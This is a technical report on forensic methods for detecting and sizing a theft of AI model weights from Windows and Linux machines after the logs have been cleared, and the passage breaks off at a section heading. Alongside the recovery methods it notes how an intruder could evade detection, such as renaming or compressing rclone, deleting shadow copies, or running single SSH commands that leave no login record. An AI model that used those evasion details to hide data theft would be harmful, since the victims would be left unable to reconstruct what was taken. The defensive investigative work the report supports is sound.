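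The team offers no explanation or test results, and nobody else appears to have published a test. But the warning comes from a Microsoft team that investigates break-ins, so it should carry more weight than general articles that describe SRUM without distinguishing between Windows editions. Investigators can test it themselves by sending a file of known size from a similar server, waiting for the next hourly write and checking whether a row appears.

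An empty network table is therefore normal on a Windows server, and is not evidence that somebody erased it or evidence against a theft. The Application Resource Usage table may still show that rclone ran, and under which account, because Microsoft's warning concerns only the network data. That table also records how many bytes each program read from disk, which should be about 1 TB for rclone if it read the weights from a local disk. But Digital Investigator cautions that researchers have not yet established how reliably these disk figures show copying. To find how much the whole server sent, the investigator would need its performance-monitoring data, if the company collected any.

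### User Access Logging

Windows Server keeps a different record, called User Access Logging, which desktop Windows lacks. It has been on by default since Windows Server 2012 and records who used the server's services, such as shared files or the web server, and from which address. Each entry covers one combination of account, source address and service, and gives the dates and times of the first and last access in a given calendar year.

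CrowdStrike's *UAL Thank Us Later* shows a sample record in which the account DOMAIN\User1 used a service once, on 12 March 2019 at 18:06:56 UTC. The source address is written as 0a0a0cc8. Each pair of characters is one hexadecimal (base 16) number, so the address is 10.10.12.200, which is on a private network.

Windows first writes new records to a file called Current.mdb. Every 24 hours it copies them into a separate database for the year, and it keeps the databases for the current year and the previous two. In October 2026, a server running since January 2024 could therefore still have records from that first month. Just after New Year, the records go back only a little over two years. Even then they go back much further than SRUM's, and could help if the owner discovers a theft a year late.

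User Access Logging records do not include byte counts or file names. They describe connections to the server, and Microsoft stresses that the address is always the source of the activity. If an intruder logged in to the server and sent the weights straight to the internet, the records might show where the intruder had connected from but not where the weights went.

It is more useful when the intruder moves the weights through a second machine. Suppose a Windows file server holds a spare copy of the weights, and the intruder copies it to a workstation and uploads it from there. User Access Logging on the server would show the workstation's address and the account. According to Digital Investigator, SRUM on the workstation should show a large amount of data received by explorer.exe, the Windows file manager, or a similar process. The upload would appear as bytes sent by rclone or a browser.

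An intruder who wanted to hide this route would have to alter records on both machines. The server's record would be most revealing if the account had never used the server from that workstation before. If the intruder took over the account and workstation of an employee who opened files on the server every day, the theft might only update the last access time.

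## Can Windows show that a copying tool was run?

Prefetch, Shimcache and Amcache are Windows stores that help programs start quickly or keep working after an upgrade. They also preserve traces of programs, which remain when the event logs are cleared. They are useful when SRUM's rows have expired, or when an investigator needs a more exact time than SRUM's hourly writes give.

Evidence of presence is weaker than evidence of execution, because an employee may have downloaded rclone and never used it.

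| | Prefetch | Shimcache | Amcache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Faster program starts | Support for older programs | An inventory of programs and drivers |
| Location | C:\Windows\Prefetch | The SYSTEM part of the registry | C:\Windows\AppCompat\Programs\Amcache.hve |
| When Windows writes it to disk | About 10 seconds after a program starts | At shutdown or restart | When some programs run or install, and during a scheduled task |
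| Main contents | Run count, last eight run times, files used at the start | Path, the file's modification time | Path, size, version, hash |
| Capacity | 1,024 files | 1,024 entries | No stated limit |
| On by default on Windows Server | No | Yes | Yes |
| What an entry proves | Execution | Presence | Presence, and sometimes execution |

### Prefetch

When a program starts, Windows monitors the files and folders it uses for about ten seconds and saves a list of them, so that it can load them sooner next time. Each list goes into a Prefetch file with a name such as RCLONE.EXE-5A3C91D7.pf. The last eight characters are a hash of the program's path, so an intruder who runs rclone from two folders leaves two files.

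A Prefetch file on Windows 8 or later contains the program's last eight run times. According to Digital Investigator, it also contains the total number of runs, and its creation date usually gives a ninth run time, because Windows creates the file within about ten seconds of the first run.

Suppose an intruder runs rclone once a night for 30 nights. The Prefetch file would show 30 runs, with exact times for nights 23 to 30 and a creation date from night 1. The other 21 runs would appear only in the total. If the intruder left rclone running for the whole month, the file would show one run and one start time. Prefetch doesn't record when a program stopped, so the month-long run could look the same as one that failed within seconds because of a mistyped password. Digital Investigator therefore treats a Prefetch file as proof that someone or something tried to run the program, not that it finished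 its work.

If rclone read the weights from a local disk, the list of files might include the first weight files it opened. It might also include rclone's configuration file, which normally contains the settings for the destination account. Most of the weight files would probably be missing, because at 100 Mbit/s rclone would send only 125 MB of the one-terabyte example in ten seconds.

Digital Investigator also claims that programs started from a command prompt usually leave no Prefetch file, but it cites no test, and Microsoft mentions no such exception. Both sources describe Prefetch files for svchost.exe, which Windows starts by itself, so a click on the desktop cannot be a requirement. If the claim were true, Prefetch would miss most uses of rclone, a command-line program. An investigator can test the claim by starting rclone from a command prompt on a similar machine and looking in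 the Prefetch folder.

Once the folder holds 1,024 files, each new one replaces an old one. Microsoft says Windows removes the oldest file first, while Digital Investigator says it removes the file of the program that has gone unused for longest. Under Microsoft's rule, rclone's file could disappear during the month-long theft even though the intruder was still using rclone every night. Under either rule, programs the investigator starts on the machine can push out older evidence, so the investigator should copy the folder first.

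A missing Prefetch file is meaningful only if Prefetch was on. It is off by default on Windows Server and may be off on desktops with solid-state drives, which gain little from it. The registry value EnablePrefetcher shows the setting. If it is 0, Windows makes no Prefetch files, and if it is 2, Windows makes them only for its own startup, so either value would explain the lack of a file for rclone. The normal desktop value is 3, so a 0 may mean that an administrator tuned the machine or that an intruder wanted to leave fewer traces.

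### Shimcache

Some older programs work on newer versions of Windows only if Windows inserts a shim, a small piece of code that adapts the program's requests to the newer system. Shimcache supports this by recording details of program files that somebody ran or that appeared in a File Explorer window. It can include programs on USB drives and network folders. nochlab's *shimcache appcompatcache internals* (2023) describes the Windows 10 entry format, which includes the file's path and modification time but no run time.

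That modification time can mislead an investigator. Rclone's *Downloads* page describes rclone as a single executable that users unpack from a zip archive. Unpacking normally keeps the modification time stored in the archive. Desktop Insights' *Rclone*, a software catalogue entry, dates version 1.74.2 to 23 May 2026. If an intruder unpacked that version during a break-in in September, the Shimcache entry would probably show a date in May or earlier. An investigator who mistook this for the run time would look for the theft about four months too early.

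The modification time can help expose a renamed program. In Microsoft's example, the entries for a.exe and scvhost.exe have identical modification times, and Microsoft concludes with high confidence that somebody renamed the first file to the second. If an entry for rclone matches one with a misleading name, the intruder may have renamed the file or unpacked the same release twice. In either case, the file with the misleading name is probably rclone.

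Windows keeps new Shimcache entries in memory and writes them to the registry only when it shuts down or restarts. If a server last restarted in June, its disk would contain no Shimcache entries from a theft in September. Cutting the power, which investigators sometimes do to preserve a disk, would destroy the entries in memory. Investigators can save these entries by copying the memory first and extracting Shimcache from the copy.

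Experts disagree about whether a Shimcache entry can prove that a program ran. Entries in Windows 7, 8 and 8.1 had a marker for execution, but Microsoft says that investigators can't use Shimcache to prove execution on Windows 10 or later. However, nochlab reports that the last four bytes of a Windows 10 entry indicate whether the program ran, and Velociraptor's *Windows.Registry.AppCompatCache* interprets a value of 1 as execution. Ray (2025) writes in *ShimCache and AmCache Forensic Analysis 2026* that a value of 1 makes execution highly likely but is not proof on its own. Ray's position is the most defensible, since Microsoft wrote the code and doesn't vouch for the marker. An investigator whose software labels rclone "executed" should look for a matching Prefetch file or SRUM row before repeating the claim in court.

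### Amcache

Amcache holds more detail about each program, including its size, version and SHA-1 hash, but Ray notes that it doesn't include the user or the command line. The way it works also changes often. Lagny tested it on Windows 7 to 10 in *Analysis of the AmCache* (2019), a study for the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and found that the results depended on a set of system libraries. Updates can replace these libraries, so two machines with the same version of Windows may keep different records.

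On the later versions of Windows 10 in the study, Amcache's main list of programs could include:

- programs with a graphical interface that ran and needed a shim
- programs and drivers that came with an installed application
- programs in folders that a scheduled task scans, namely the desktop and the two Program Files folders.

Only an entry for a graphical program that needed a shim proves that the program ran. The others show that Windows found a file.

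A program can enter such an inventory without running, as one of Lagny's experiments shows. On Windows 7, Lagny put a copy of the Windows command prompt, renamed malware.exe, in the folder of an installed network analysis program. The next scheduled task recorded malware.exe and its hash in a predecessor of today's Amcache file. Windows listed every program in the folder, whether or not anyone had run it.

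The date of an Amcache entry also doesn't reliably show when a program ran. If somebody put rclone on the desktop on Monday and never ran it, and the scheduled task next ran on Wednesday, the entry would have Wednesday's date. If somebody ran rclone on Tuesday, the entry might have Tuesday's date, but nothing in the entry would show whether the date came from running rclone or from the scheduled task.

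Amcache is particularly unreliable for detecting rclone, which has no installer and normally no graphical interface. Lagny found that, from the first release of Windows 10, Amcache seemed to leave out most non-graphical programs unless they belonged to an installed application or to Windows itself. An intruder who ran rclone from C:\Users\Public might therefore leave no entry, while a copy on the desktop that was never run could produce one. Lagny cautions against drawing conclusions from a missing entry, which the tests were not designed to explain. The tests predate Windows 11, so an investigator should repeat them on the version being examined.

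Some guidance still treats Amcache as evidence of execution. Securelist's *Forensic journey*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes the same three groups of programs and says that Amcache is not a true execution log. But its summary table gives "presence = likely executed" for the whole list, which would include programs that the scheduled task only found on the desktop.

The article's own example goes further than this rule. An employee denies using suspicious software, but Amcache has an entry for winscp.exe, a file-transfer program, in their Downloads folder. Kaspersky concludes that the employee probably used the program to transfer files and then deleted it. Lagny's findings make it reasonable to infer that the program ran, because WinSCP has a graphical interface and Downloads is not one of the scanned folders. But the entry does not show that WinSCP transferred anything,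 and the same reasoning would not work for a copy of the program on the desktop.

### Matching a partial hash to rclone

Amcache's hash can identify rclone even after somebody has renamed or deleted it, but it covers no more than the first 31,457,280 bytes of a file (30 × 1,048,576). For a file of *n* bytes, Windows calculates

Amcache hash = SHA-1 of the first min(*n*, 31,457,280) bytes.

Rclone is well over the limit. Desktop Insights gives its size on 64-bit Windows as 85 MB in June 2026, so the hash covers only about 37% of the program. The compressed download is much smaller, at 24.7 MB for the 64-bit Windows archive of version 1.70.2 (SourceForge, 2025). An investigator who checked only the download size could wrongly conclude that Amcache had hashed all of rclone.

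Searching for the partial hash in VirusTotal, a public database of known files, will normally find nothing, because such databases index the hashes of whole files. An ordinary copy of rclone may then look like custom malware. The list of SHA-1 values published with each rclone release doesn't help, because it covers the downloadable archives and not the program inside them.

The investigator can make a valid comparison in four steps:

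1. Note the file size and any version number in the Amcache entry, and remove the four zeros that Windows adds to the front of the hash.
2. Download the rclone releases that could match, and unpack rclone.exe from each.
3. Calculate the SHA-1 hash of the first 31,457,280 bytes of each program.
4. Compare the results with the Amcache hash, and the full file sizes with the recorded size.

To test the main assumption behind this method, Kaspersky's Securelist analysts cut a large program down to its first 31,457,280 bytes. The hash of that part matched the one in Amcache. The Amcache entry still listed the size of the whole file, which provides a second check.

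A match on both hash and size is strong evidence that the file was that release of rclone, because two releases would almost certainly differ somewhere in their first 30 million bytes. A change after those bytes that kept the file the same length would still produce a match, but a thief who wanted to disguise rclone would do better to change the beginning, which would alter the hash.

Compressing the program would also disguise it. UPX, a free tool that shrinks programs but leaves them runnable, can reduce an older version of rclone from 45 MB to about 12 MB. Amcache would then hold a hash of the whole compressed file, but that hash wouldn't match any official release. Desktop Insights reports that rclone has no code signature (a developer's cryptographic mark of origin), so an investigator who recovered the compressed file couldn't identify it by signature either.

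### The Microsoft Protection Log

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, writes a plain-text troubleshooting log called the Microsoft Protection Log, or MPLog. The log is in C:\ProgramData\Microsoft\Windows Defender\Support, separate from the event logs. It includes estimates of how much Defender's scans affect each program. An estimate includes the program's name, the number of files Defender scanned as the program used them, the total scanning time, and the path of the file that took longest to scan.

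CrowdStrike used these estimates in a ransomware investigation. Its analysts knew that rclone had run on an encrypted machine, but they had no record of the command, which would have included the source folder. They searched the log for "rclone.exe" and found that Defender had scanned 32,873 files that rclone accessed. The file that took longest to scan was in a payroll folder on a separate file server, which linked rclone to that folder.

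CrowdStrike treats the number of scanned files as a guide to how many the intruders may have taken. The guide is rough because rclone can read a file without sending it, and Defender may not scan every file that rclone reads. The number also doesn't show how much data was taken. If the 32,873 files averaged 1 MB, they would total about 33 GB, while the one-terabyte example could be only 100 files of 10 GB each. A theft of model weights might therefore look small in this log.

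The logged path also may not represent the other files rclone read, because the log records the file that was slowest to scan. In CrowdStrike's case, that file was an executable program, which is not typical of a payroll folder. In a theft of weights, a path to a weight file would be valuable evidence of what rclone had read, but the slowest scan might equally be of an unrelated file.

Other entries in the log can help with Amcache's partial hash. When Defender checks a file with Microsoft's cloud protection service, it can log the file's path and its SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes. If it logged hashes of the whole rclone.exe file, the investigator could look them up directly. However, a machine that relied on another antivirus program may have no useful MPLog entries. CrowdStrike also warns that the log's format has changed and that the log needs more research.

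### Tools that were already on the machine

These records are most useful when the copying program isn't normally found on the computer. A thief could instead use PowerShell or curl, which come with current versions of Windows, or a copy of rclone that the company had installed for backups. Amcache and Shimcache might then contain only an entry from before the break-in, which wouldn't be evidence of the theft.

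Prefetch would add the thief's run to the existing file, but the file keeps only the last eight run times. If a backup job started rclone every hour, its runs would replace the thief's run time within about eight hours. After that, the theft would remain only as one extra run in a total that might be in the thousands. An examiner could tell the theft from a backup by the command line, which would normally contain a different destination, but none of the three stores records command lines.

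If the thief drags the files to another drive in File Explorer, no separate copying program starts, so ShellBags, the registry entries that store each user's folder view settings, could be more informative. According to Microsoft, they record the first and last time a user interacted with a folder, including folders on network and removable drives. This could show that an account had opened the folder containing the weights. But ShellBags generally don't list individual files, and they don't cover folders that the user visited only from a command prompt.

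### Why these records don't show how much data left

Prefetch, Shimcache, Amcache and MPLog don't record how many bytes a program sent, because Windows doesn't use that number to start programs faster, check their compatibility or measure the delay from antivirus scans. On a Windows server, where SRUM's network table is also empty, an investigator may be able to show that rclone ran and perhaps name a file it read, but will need another source for the amount of data sent.

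On a desktop, an investigator can combine the start time from Prefetch with the amount of data sent from SRUM. Suppose Prefetch shows rclone starting at 03:03, and SRUM's first row for it, written at 03:23, shows 15 GB sent. If rclone began sending at once, it averaged 100 Mbit/s over those 20 minutes. At that rate, the one-terabyte transfer in the example would have finished at about 01:16 the next morning, so the investigator would know which 22 hours of flow records to request.

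## Can deleted Windows logs be recovered from shadow copies?

A shadow copy can hold the event log as it was before an intruder cleared it. It can also hold an older SRUM database with rows that the intruder destroyed or that have since expired. This works only if Windows made the copy between the theft and the clearing, and the copy still exists when the investigator arrives.

### How Windows keeps an earlier state of a disk

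The Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS) makes snapshots of a whole volume, such as the C: drive, so that backup programs can copy files that other programs are using. According to Microsoft's *Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS)*, VSS signals programs to finish what they are writing, then blocks all writes to the volume for up to ten seconds while it creates the snapshot.

Windows copies almost nothing at that moment. It treats the volume as a series of 16 KB blocks and saves a block only when a program is about to change it, a method called copy-on-write. The old contents go into a file called a store, and a second file, the catalog, lists the snapshots with their dates. Kobayashi and Suzuki, in *Reconstruct the World From Vanished Shadow*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, illustrate the process with a file of three blocks, here called A, B and C:

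| Event | Live disk | Store 1 | Store 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows makes snapshot 1 | A B C | Empty | |
| A program changes A | A′ B C | A | |
| Windows makes snapshot 2 | A′ B C | A | Empty |
| A program changes A′ and B | A″ B′ C | A | A′, B |

To show the file at snapshot 2, Windows takes the live blocks and puts A′ and B back from store 2, which gives A′ B C. To show it at snapshot 1, Windows then replaces A′ with A from store 1. An old snapshot therefore depends on the live disk and every later store.

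Reading a file doesn't change its blocks, so when a thief copies 1 TB of weights, the reads add nothing to the shadow copy stores. Shadow copies are still useful because Windows writes log entries and SRUM rows during the theft, and later snapshots preserve them.

A volume's shadow copies share a limited space, often 10% of the volume according to Microsoft's *Scalability Factors for Shadow Copies*. When that space fills up, Windows deletes the oldest copy first. A program that rewrites a lot of data can therefore cause Windows to delete old copies even if nobody meant to remove them. Windows also keeps no more than 512 shadow copies per volume.

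### Recovering a cleared log

Suppose a workstation makes a snapshot every Monday at noon. The rclone transfer runs from 03:03 on Saturday 12 September 2026 to 01:16 on Sunday, as in the earlier example. On Wednesday 16 September the intruder clears the Security log and deletes the SRUM database. The investigator arrives a week later and works in this order:

1. Copy the whole disk before doing anything else, because activity on the machine could push out the oldest snapshot.
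2. List the snapshots in the copy and mount each one, which makes it readable like an ordinary drive.
3. Extract the SRUM database, and the Security log from C:\Windows\System32\winevt\Logs.
4. Compare each version with the live one.

The comparison would look like this:

| Source | Security log | SRUM rows for rclone |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of 7 September | Intact, ends on 7 September | None |
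| Snapshot of 14 September | Intact, includes the intruder's login | 23 or 24 rows, about 1 TB sent |
| Snapshot of 21 September | Short, begins on 16 September | None |
| Live disk | Short, begins on 16 September | None |

The log was intact at noon on 14 September and short a week later, so somebody cleared it in between. Event 1102 normally gives the exact time, so the interval is most useful when that event is missing. If the event is there, the recovered log may contain the matching login, provided the session began before the snapshot.

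On a busy machine, the login could still be missing from the snapshot. If the Security log filled as fast as the one on the busy server described earlier, the copy in Monday noon's snapshot would go back only to Sunday afternoon. The SRUM rows, which last much longer, would survive. A snapshot can also extend SRUM's history. A 60-day-old snapshot whose database covers the previous 30 to 60 days lets the investigator see 90 to 120 days back.

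In SANS's *Introduction to Shadow Timelines*, Rob Lee extends the comparison to every file on the volume. He runs a file-listing tool on the live volume and on each snapshot, then sorts the results into one timeline. If rclone.exe or its Prefetch file appears in the snapshot of 14 September but not on the live disk, a person or a process removed it after that date.

Shadow copies on newer desktop versions of Windows may save only part of the volume. In *VSS Does Not Protect User Data* (Internet Initiative Japan, December 2017), Kobayashi put ten PDF files on a desktop, made a snapshot, deleted the files and tried to recover them. All ten came back intact on Windows 7 and on server editions, but on Windows 10 all ten were damaged, with stretches of zeros in place of data. He traced the damage to ScopeSnapshots, a function that since Windows 8 has limited snapshots of the C: drive to files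 related to Windows itself.

Kobayashi did not test event logs or the SRUM database. Both are in Windows' own folders, so they probably count as system files, but an investigator should check recovered copies for stretches of zeros. Windows 11 still uses the function. A December 2025 record in Detection Wiki's *Microsoft-Windows-System-Restore* shows a machine starting to apply it to a new snapshot.

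### When no snapshot falls between the theft and the clearing

Now suppose the intruder cleans up at 06:00 on Sunday 13 September, less than five hours after the transfer ends. The snapshot of 7 September is too early to contain the theft. The snapshot of 14 September contains an already cleared log and no SRUM rows for rclone. The investigator learns that the log was cleared that week but recovers nothing about the theft.

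The chance of this depends on how quickly the intruder acts. If Windows makes a snapshot every *T* hours and the intruder erases a record *D* hours after its creation, at a time unrelated to the schedule, the probability that a snapshot captured the record is

P = min(1, D/T).

About 27 hours pass between the start of the transfer and the clearing. With weekly snapshots, the chance of capturing the login is 27/168, or 16%. With one snapshot every 30 days, it is about 4%. Daily snapshots would certainly capture it.

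Weekly snapshots make a slow theft much harder to hide. If the intruder spread the copy evenly over 30 days and destroyed the SRUM database at the end, the last snapshot would still show at least 23 days of the transfer, or about 767 GB.

### Which machines make snapshots by default

Windows 11 has two features that make snapshots of its own drive. The older one, System Restore, makes them around events such as updates. According to Forensics Wiki's *Windows shadow volumes*, since Windows 7 System Restore also makes one after seven days without a snapshot. However, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available* (Vargas, 2026) describes System Restore as "event-triggered or manual only". Vargas works at Microsoft and writes about the current version, so an investigator shouldn't count on weekly snapshots.

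These snapshots now expire after 60 days on Windows 11 24H2, according to Microsoft's *June 10, 2025—KB5060842 (OS Build 26100.4349)* (2025). Windows Latest's *Windows 11 24H2 System Restore points now expire after 60 days* (2025) reports that Windows 11 previously kept them for between 10 and 90 days, mostly 10. Microsoft's support page *Point-in-time restore for Windows* still gives the period as indefinite if there is enough disk space, but the update note is more specific and probably more reliable.

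The newer feature, point-in-time restore, became generally available in June 2026. It takes a snapshot every 24 hours, including users' own files, and deletes each snapshot after 72 hours.

| Machine | What makes snapshots by default | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 Home, or Pro without central management | Point-in-time restore, if the Windows volume is at least 200 GB | Up to 72 hours |
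| Windows 11 Enterprise or Education, or Pro under company management | Point-in-time restore, but only from version 26H2 | Up to 72 hours |
| Windows 11 24H2 with System Restore switched on | System Restore | Up to 60 days |
| Windows Server | Nothing, until an administrator enables shadow copies on a volume | Until space runs out or the number reaches its limit |

An AI developer's workstations are probably under company management, so before version 26H2 many of them would have no daily snapshots. Even with daily snapshots on, the investigator would have to move quickly, because a snapshot from the Sunday after the theft would disappear on Wednesday unless somebody had copied the disk or switched off the machine by then.

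On servers, an administrator enables shadow copies for each volume, according to the Microsoft guidance in Sutcliffe's *Specify the volume space for Shadow Copy (shadowstorage)*. Backup software also creates shadow copies on servers, but it may delete them once it has copied the data elsewhere.

### Rebuilding a deleted snapshot

Intruders often delete shadow copies, and Windows offers no way to recover them. Kobayashi and Suzuki examined what remains on the disk after somebody runs the command that deletes all snapshots. Windows overwrites almost the whole catalog with zeros, so the creation dates are lost, but it leaves the stores almost intact. For a few minutes the file system still lists the catalog and stores as deleted files, and then it removes those entries.

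General recovery software uses carving, which searches free space for recognisable pieces of files. Carving works poorly on a shadow copy store because the store holds separate 16 KB blocks with no file names or dates. A Security log of the default size would fill 1,280 of these blocks. The store doesn't contain blocks that were never changed, so the investigator has to combine it with the live volume.

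Kobayashi and Suzuki's solution uses three programs:

1. vss_carver searches the disk image for the parts of each store, which always appear in the same order, and builds a new catalog from them.
2. vss_catalog_manipulator lets the investigator rearrange or remove snapshots in that catalog.
3. A modified version of vshadowmount, an existing open-source tool, combines the new catalog, the recovered stores and the disk image into readable snapshots.

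The second program is necessary because vss_carver has to guess the order of the snapshots. It assumes that newer stores are later on the disk, gives the last one the current date and dates each earlier one an hour before the next. If the guess is wrong, the reconstruction may apply old blocks in the wrong order and produce a state that never existed. The invented dates cannot show when somebody tampered with a log. But if the newest entry in a recovered log is from 14 September, and the computer's clock was right, Windows made the snapshot on or after that date.

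To test the tools, Kobayashi and Suzuki created ten files each of 3 KB, 5 MB and 15 MB, took a snapshot, and added one byte to the beginning of every file. They then tried three kinds of deletion:

| Test | What they did next | vss_carver and modified vshadowmount | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted all snapshots | Restored every file | One older commercial version succeeded |
| 2 | Deleted the snapshots and files, then copied and deleted ten 5 MB files five times | Restored every file | None succeeded |
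| 3 | Ran the TeslaCrypt ransomware | Restored every file | None succeeded |

A Windows 7 disk that had been in use for a month had three existing snapshots, and vss_carver found a fourth that Windows had deleted.

These results are impressive, but the tests were fairly easy. The second test wrote only 250 MB of new data, which a working computer could exceed within minutes. Adding a byte to the beginning of a file also moves everything after it, so Windows had probably saved all the old blocks before the snapshots were deleted. Kobayashi and Suzuki did not test what happens if an intruder deletes the snapshots before clearing the log. Windows would then no longer need to save the log's remaining blocks, and the rebuilt snapshot might contain only part of the log.

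The tool has been updated since 2018. The requirements for a later version include a patched copy of the library behind vshadowmount and a fast processor and disk (mnrkbys, *vss_carver* documentation).

### What solid-state drives change

Deleted snapshots are much less likely to survive on solid-state drives, a problem that Kobayashi and Suzuki's talk does not discuss. When Windows frees space on such a drive, it normally sends a command called TRIM, which lets the drive erase the old contents in the background. Brant writes in *The problem of recovering data from SSD drives* that TRIM generally makes it impossible to recover deleted data from an internal solid-state drive, and that it is likely to be on by default in Windows 7 and later.

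Forensic Focus' *Recovering Evidence from SSD Drives in 2014* says there are many exceptions to the rule that TRIM destroys deleted evidence. The article is twelve years old, though, and an exception helps only if it applies to the drive being examined. On a current laptop, the investigator will probably recover little from a deleted snapshot but can still run vss_carver on a copy of the disk.

TRIM is not a threat to a snapshot that still exists, because its store is a file in use.

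### Finding log records in free space

An investigator without a usable snapshot can search the disk's free space for the deleted log. Murphey (2007), in *Automated Windows Event Log Forensics*, studied Windows XP and Server 2003, where emptying a log deleted the old file and started a new one, often elsewhere on the disk. The old log could then stay intact in free space.

Many logs recovered this way would not open because their headers were marked as out of date. The logging service set this mark while it was running and kept the current positions of the oldest and newest entries in a trailer after the last entry. Murphey's program FixEvt finds the trailer, copies 16 bytes from it into the header and marks the log as clean, without changing the entries.

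Murphey describes a fictional case, which he calls typical, of a 60 GB disk that somebody had reformatted before reinstalling Windows. Carving produces 100 log files, but only two will open. FixEvt repairs another 50, and 46 of the resulting 52 pass a full check. Half of those 46 are empty or nearly empty, but the other 23 contain a total of 69,000 events spanning 18 months.

Windows Vista introduced a new log format, EVTX, which needs different methods. An EVTX file consists of chunks, each with its own header, checksums and entries. To save space, entries of the same kind share a template. A login entry might contain only an account name and a time, while the template supplies their labels. According to the documentation for *EVTXtract*, a tool that recovers such entries from free space or copies of memory, a complete entry often depends on others nearby. An investigator who finds the values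 but not the template may have a name and a time without knowing what happened.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018) developed a method that reassembles chunks using their entry numbers and checksums, described in *A Novel File Carving Algorithm for EVTX Logs*. They deleted all the log files from three Windows systems and made a 20 GB disk image of each. The method's stricter setting accepts only complete logs, while the broader one also tries to match damaged entries to templates.

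| System | Original entries | Recovered, strict setting | Recovered, broad setting | Correct entries, broad setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 | 5,210 | 76.9% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Windows 8 | 6,020 | 85.1% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Windows 10 | 15,248 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

EnCase, a widely used commercial program, recovered none of these entries. The strict setting is safer for a court case because it produced no false entries, but the broad setting is better for finding leads.

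The percentages are probably close to a best case. Xu and colleagues imaged the disks soon after deleting the logs, before weeks of ordinary use could overwrite them. They deleted the log files rather than clearing them with the Windows command, and Murphey's finding about clearing comes from much older versions of Windows. An investigator could clear a log on a similar machine to see whether the old entries remain in free space.

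Velociraptor can run this kind of search remotely, across the physical disk and any shadow copies, so a company can check many machines without copying every disk. Lasting shadow copies are not available on Windows volumes that use ReFS, a newer file system than the usual NTFS. However, *Forensic Analysis of the Resilient File System* (2020) describes a carver that can reconstruct older states of files from ReFS's copy-on-write.

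### Snapshots and backups kept off the host

All the shadow copies described so far are on the machine's own disks, where an intruder with administrator rights can delete them. A backup is a separate copy of the data, usually on another machine or medium. Microsoft's *KB5005357—Delete Volume Shadow Copies* says that deleting shadow copies should not affect backups created outside VSS, so a backup from 14 September would still contain the intact log even if the intruder had deleted every shadow copy on the workstation.

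Some companies keep their servers' data on a storage array, a separate system of disks that can make its own snapshots. Administrators can load a snapshot onto a different server to examine it. But when Windows requests the snapshot, the original server may also have some control over it. Microsoft says DiskShadow, a program included with Windows Server, can manage both hardware and software snapshots. Snapshots that the array makes on its own schedule are safer than those Windows requests if the intruder has no password for the array.

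The system running a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one) can copy the entire virtual disk. An intruder who controls only the virtual machine normally can't reach that copy. Windows 365, Microsoft's virtual desktop rental service, always makes restore points and keeps them for up to a month, compared with 72 hours for the local feature.

A backup of a virtual machine may also contain older shadow copies. *Hidden trick to find a file that has exceeded retention*, a post on a forum for users of Veeam's backup software, describes restoring a server from a backup with the network disconnected and finding the shadow copy that had existed when the backup was made. If an intruder cleared a server's log on 16 September without deleting the shadow copies, a backup from 30 September would contain the cleared log, but it could also contain a shadow copy from 14 September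 with the original. Investigators could still find that shadow copy in the backup if they began work in December, long after the server had discarded it.

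## What remains on a Linux server after its logs are cleared?

Most servers that train and run large models use Linux, which has no equivalent of SRUM and by default keeps no history of how many bytes each program sent. The kernel (the core of the operating system) counts some of the data that a running process reads and writes, but discards the counts when the process ends.

Linux also normally keeps most of its logs, including login history, the system journal, the audit log and the package history, in /var/log or its subfolders, so an intruder with administrator (root) access can delete them all with one command. Linux has no standard equivalent of Windows event 1102 to record the deletion. Anything the intruder missed in /var/log survives, as does anything Linux keeps elsewhere.

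| Record | What it proves | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| wtmp and btmp | Successful and failed logins | Usually | One to two months |
| lastlog | The latest login of each account | Usually | Until the account's next login |
| systemd journal | Messages from services, including logins | Yes, but sometimes only in memory | Until it is full, or until a restart if it is in memory |
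| Process accounting | A program ran, under which account and for how long | No | Often about a month |
| Audit log | Logins and, with extra rules, full commands | Depends on the distribution | 40 MB of entries on a typical setup |
| Shell history | Somebody typed a command | Yes | The last 500 commands or more |
| Package database | Software that somebody installed | Yes | Until somebody removes the software |
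| File access times | Something read the file | Yes, with limits | Until a later read replaces them |
| systemd IP accounting | Bytes that a service sent | No | While the service runs, then in the journal |

### Login records

The file wtmp lists logins, logouts and restarts, and btmp lists failed logins. Both are binary files, so an intruder who removes lines from the text logs with an editor may overlook them. A wtmp entry gives the account, the time and usually the address the user connected from. Most Linux distributions start a new wtmp file every month and keep one old one. The command that displays the file also prints its start date, so a file that begins the day after a suspected theft is worth investigating.

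Someone may have logged in even if wtmp has no entry for them. SSH, the usual program for remote access to Linux, normally adds an entry only when it opens an interactive terminal. An intruder who runs a single command over SSH, or fetches files with scp, leaves a line in the authentication log but normally none in wtmp.

These files are also going out of use because their format cannot store dates after 2038. Debian 13 no longer includes the standard commands for reading them. Their replacements, wtmpdb and lastlog2, use small databases that may be outside /var/log, so an intruder running an old cleaning script could miss them.

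### The journal and its seal

On most distributions, a program called systemd starts and supervises services and collects their messages in a log called the journal. According to Debian's manual, the automatic storage setting saves the journal to disk only if /var/log/journal exists. Otherwise the journal stays in memory and disappears at the next restart. On disk, it can normally grow to a tenth of the file system or 4 GB, whichever is smaller.

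A cleared systemd journal can show roughly how many entries are missing, because each entry has a sequence number and the numbering normally continues when systemd starts a new file. If the oldest surviving entry is number 250,000, about 250,000 entries came before it. If the journal is far below its size limit, systemd did not delete them to save space. An intruder who deletes the whole journal folder and restarts the logging service may reset the numbering.

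The systemd journal has an optional seal that can expose changes to old entries. The Arch Linux manual page *journald.conf(5)* lists sealing as enabled, but it works only if an administrator has created a sealing key. The administrator keeps a matching verification key on another machine. By default, systemd seals the newest entries every 15 minutes, calculates the next key from the current one, and erases the current one. The calculation cannot be reversed, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot reseal entries sealed with earlier keys.

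Sealing the systemd journal protects only part of the record of a theft. An intruder who gains root access at 03:03 can forge every entry from then on, including all those that record the copying of data. Sealing protects earlier entries, such as weeks of failed attempts to get in, but it does not stop the intruder from deleting them. In 2023, the public CVE catalogue of software flaws listed ways to alter or truncate a sealed journal in systemd 253 so that it would still pass its integrity check, although systemd's developers disputed that these were vulnerabilities.

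### Process accounting and the audit system

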